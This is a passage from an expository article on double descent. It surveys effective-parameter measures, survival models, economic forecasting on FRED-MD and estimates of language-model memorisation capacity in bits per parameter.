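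In regression on random features, the switch is less obvious. With 10,000 samples and 12,000 features, the minimum-norm solution uses only 10,000 independent combinations of the features. Curth and colleagues show that it is equivalent to finding these combinations without using the labels and then fitting one coefficient to each. The 2,000 excess features improve the combinations without adding fitted coefficients. Curth and colleagues again got simple curves when they varied the number of fitted combinations and the number of excess features separately. By alternating between the two, they produced several peaks, including some away from the interpolation threshold.

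They also propose a better measure of complexity. All these models predict a weighted sum of the training labels:

f(x) = Σμ sμ(x) yμ

The effective number of parameters is P times the average of Σμ sμ(x)² over test inputs. For example, if a model averages the labels of the k nearest samples, each of those samples has weight 1/k and the effective number is P/k. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

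The sample-count peak in linear regression is a hard test for this argument. In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, the fitting rule and the number of raw parameters both stay fixed, so there is no second way of adding parameters. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the error in large problems. It shows that, under certain assumptions, confidence intervals for the error at two sample sizes can confirm that the larger sample does worse, so the peak does not come from averaging over unusual training sets.

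The effective number of parameters changes with the number of samples, even when the number of weights is fixed. The variance over label noise is this number times σ0²/P, so the earlier formulas give the effective number for Gaussian inputs. For a model with N0 = 100 weights, it averages 51 at 50 samples, 9,604 at 98, 306 at 150 and 111 at 1,000.

Let v be the effective number divided by P. For large problems and a linear target of unit strength, the test error is 1/(1 + v) + σ0²v below the threshold and σ0²v above it. Plotted against v, the first is a U-shaped curve (if σ0² is below 1) and the second is a straight line. The peak disappears only because v is the variance per unit of label noise, which goes to infinity at the threshold. The new axis doesn't explain this divergence, which comes from the nearly singular kernel matrix.

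The critique is therefore strongest for trees and boosting, where the original curves join two different kinds of model. Curth and colleagues leave open whether it extends to deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues widen a single architecture throughout their curves, so any second axis of complexity would have to be hidden, as it is in random features regression.

### When no finite weights give the best fit

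Squared error can reach zero at finite weights, but many other losses cannot. The logistic loss for a two-class problem is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. This loss falls from 0.0067 at m = 5 to 0.000045 at m = 10 but is never zero for finite m, so training can keep increasing the weights forever.

Liu, Cai and Li (2025), in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, argue that this weakens double descent. Survival models predict the time until an event such as death, often from patients who left the study before it happened. No model can match an event time that was never observed, so the usual definition of an exact fit does not apply. They therefore define the interpolation threshold as the smallest number of parameters at which the training loss reaches its lowest possible value, and ask separately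 whether finite weights can reach that value.

The researchers trained four kinds of neural survival model on synthetic data. In all four, the training loss approached its lower limit as the models grew, but the test losses differed:

- **PC-Hazard**, which treats time as continuous, had a clear second descent that levelled off above the earlier minimum.
- **DeepSurv**, also a continuous-time model, had a weaker one.
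- **Nnet-Survival and N-MTLR**, which divide time into intervals, had only a brief dip after the threshold, followed by a sharp and lasting rise.

The largest models were therefore never the best choice. The study measures total loss, so it does not show whether the late rise comes from bias or variance. A best fit at infinity does not by itself prevent double descent, because the image networks of Nakkiran and colleagues used cross-entropy, a generalisation of the logistic loss to many classes, and their classification error still had a clear peak.

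### Economic forecasts

Economic forecasters have many indicators and few observations, so their data are a natural place to look for the peak. The monthly American dataset FRED-MD has more than 120 series, with some 400 to 800 months of data. Carriero and colleagues forecast inflation, real personal income, industrial production and unemployment. They started with a model that used only the previous value of each series, then added more and more principal components of the other indicators. For all four targets, the squared forecast error rose sharply as the number of parameters approached the number of observations, then fell and levelled off.

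This peak appears in real data with no added noise, in a linear model that violates the usual assumption of independent samples. The curves show only the total error, and the paper calculates bias and variance from formulas instead of measuring them.

Carriero and colleagues had too few indicators to reach the strongly overparameterised regime, where theory predicts harmless overfitting, so they added synthetic copies of the indicators, generated from an estimated model of their common factors. They prove that with infinitely many copies the method becomes kernel ridge regression. In forecasts 1 to 12 months ahead, the resulting model beat a standard factor model for 92–99% of the monthly series, with small gains at short horizons and larger ones at long horizons. Having more parameters than observations did not by itself produce the best forecasts. Carriero and colleagues attribute the gains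 to the well-behaved kernel, whose ridge penalty comes from the random variation in the copies, rather than to overparameterisation itself.

### Language models and capacity in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure both model capacity and dataset size in bits. Parameter and sample counts are poor units for language models, because a long text constrains a model more than a short one. They measure how much of a text a model has memorised by how much further the text can be compressed with the model's help. They define capacity as the most bits a model can memorise from any dataset.

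To measure it, they trained small GPT-2-style transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so any compression must come from memorisation. The models had 100,000 to 20 million parameters and trained for a million steps, with five random seeds for each dataset size. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters stored 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

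Morris and colleagues then repeated the training on deduplicated web text. The test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity in bits and fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded that capacity. They had measured the capacity on entirely different data, which makes this a stronger test of where the peak falls than locating the threshold from the training error of the same models. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each text separately has to store what the texts have in common. They report only losses and do not separate bias from variance.

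The figure of 3.6 bits is not universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data measurement with much smaller transformers, 10 to 22 units wide, and datasets of 1,000 to 9,300 examples. The fitted line gives 0.78 bits per extra parameter. Both studies measure how much the networks stored during training, so the true limits could be higher. The gap between their results suggests that architecture and training strongly affect how much a network stores per parameter.

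Even so, the larger figure can be used to estimate how close current models come to the threshold. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be 3.6 gigabytes. Even if compression reduced the text to a tenth of its size, there would be almost 200 times as much data as the model could memorise. This extrapolates far beyond the sizes at which anyone measured capacity, but large language models may show no peak as they grow because they are trained on far more data than they can memorise and so never come near the threshold.
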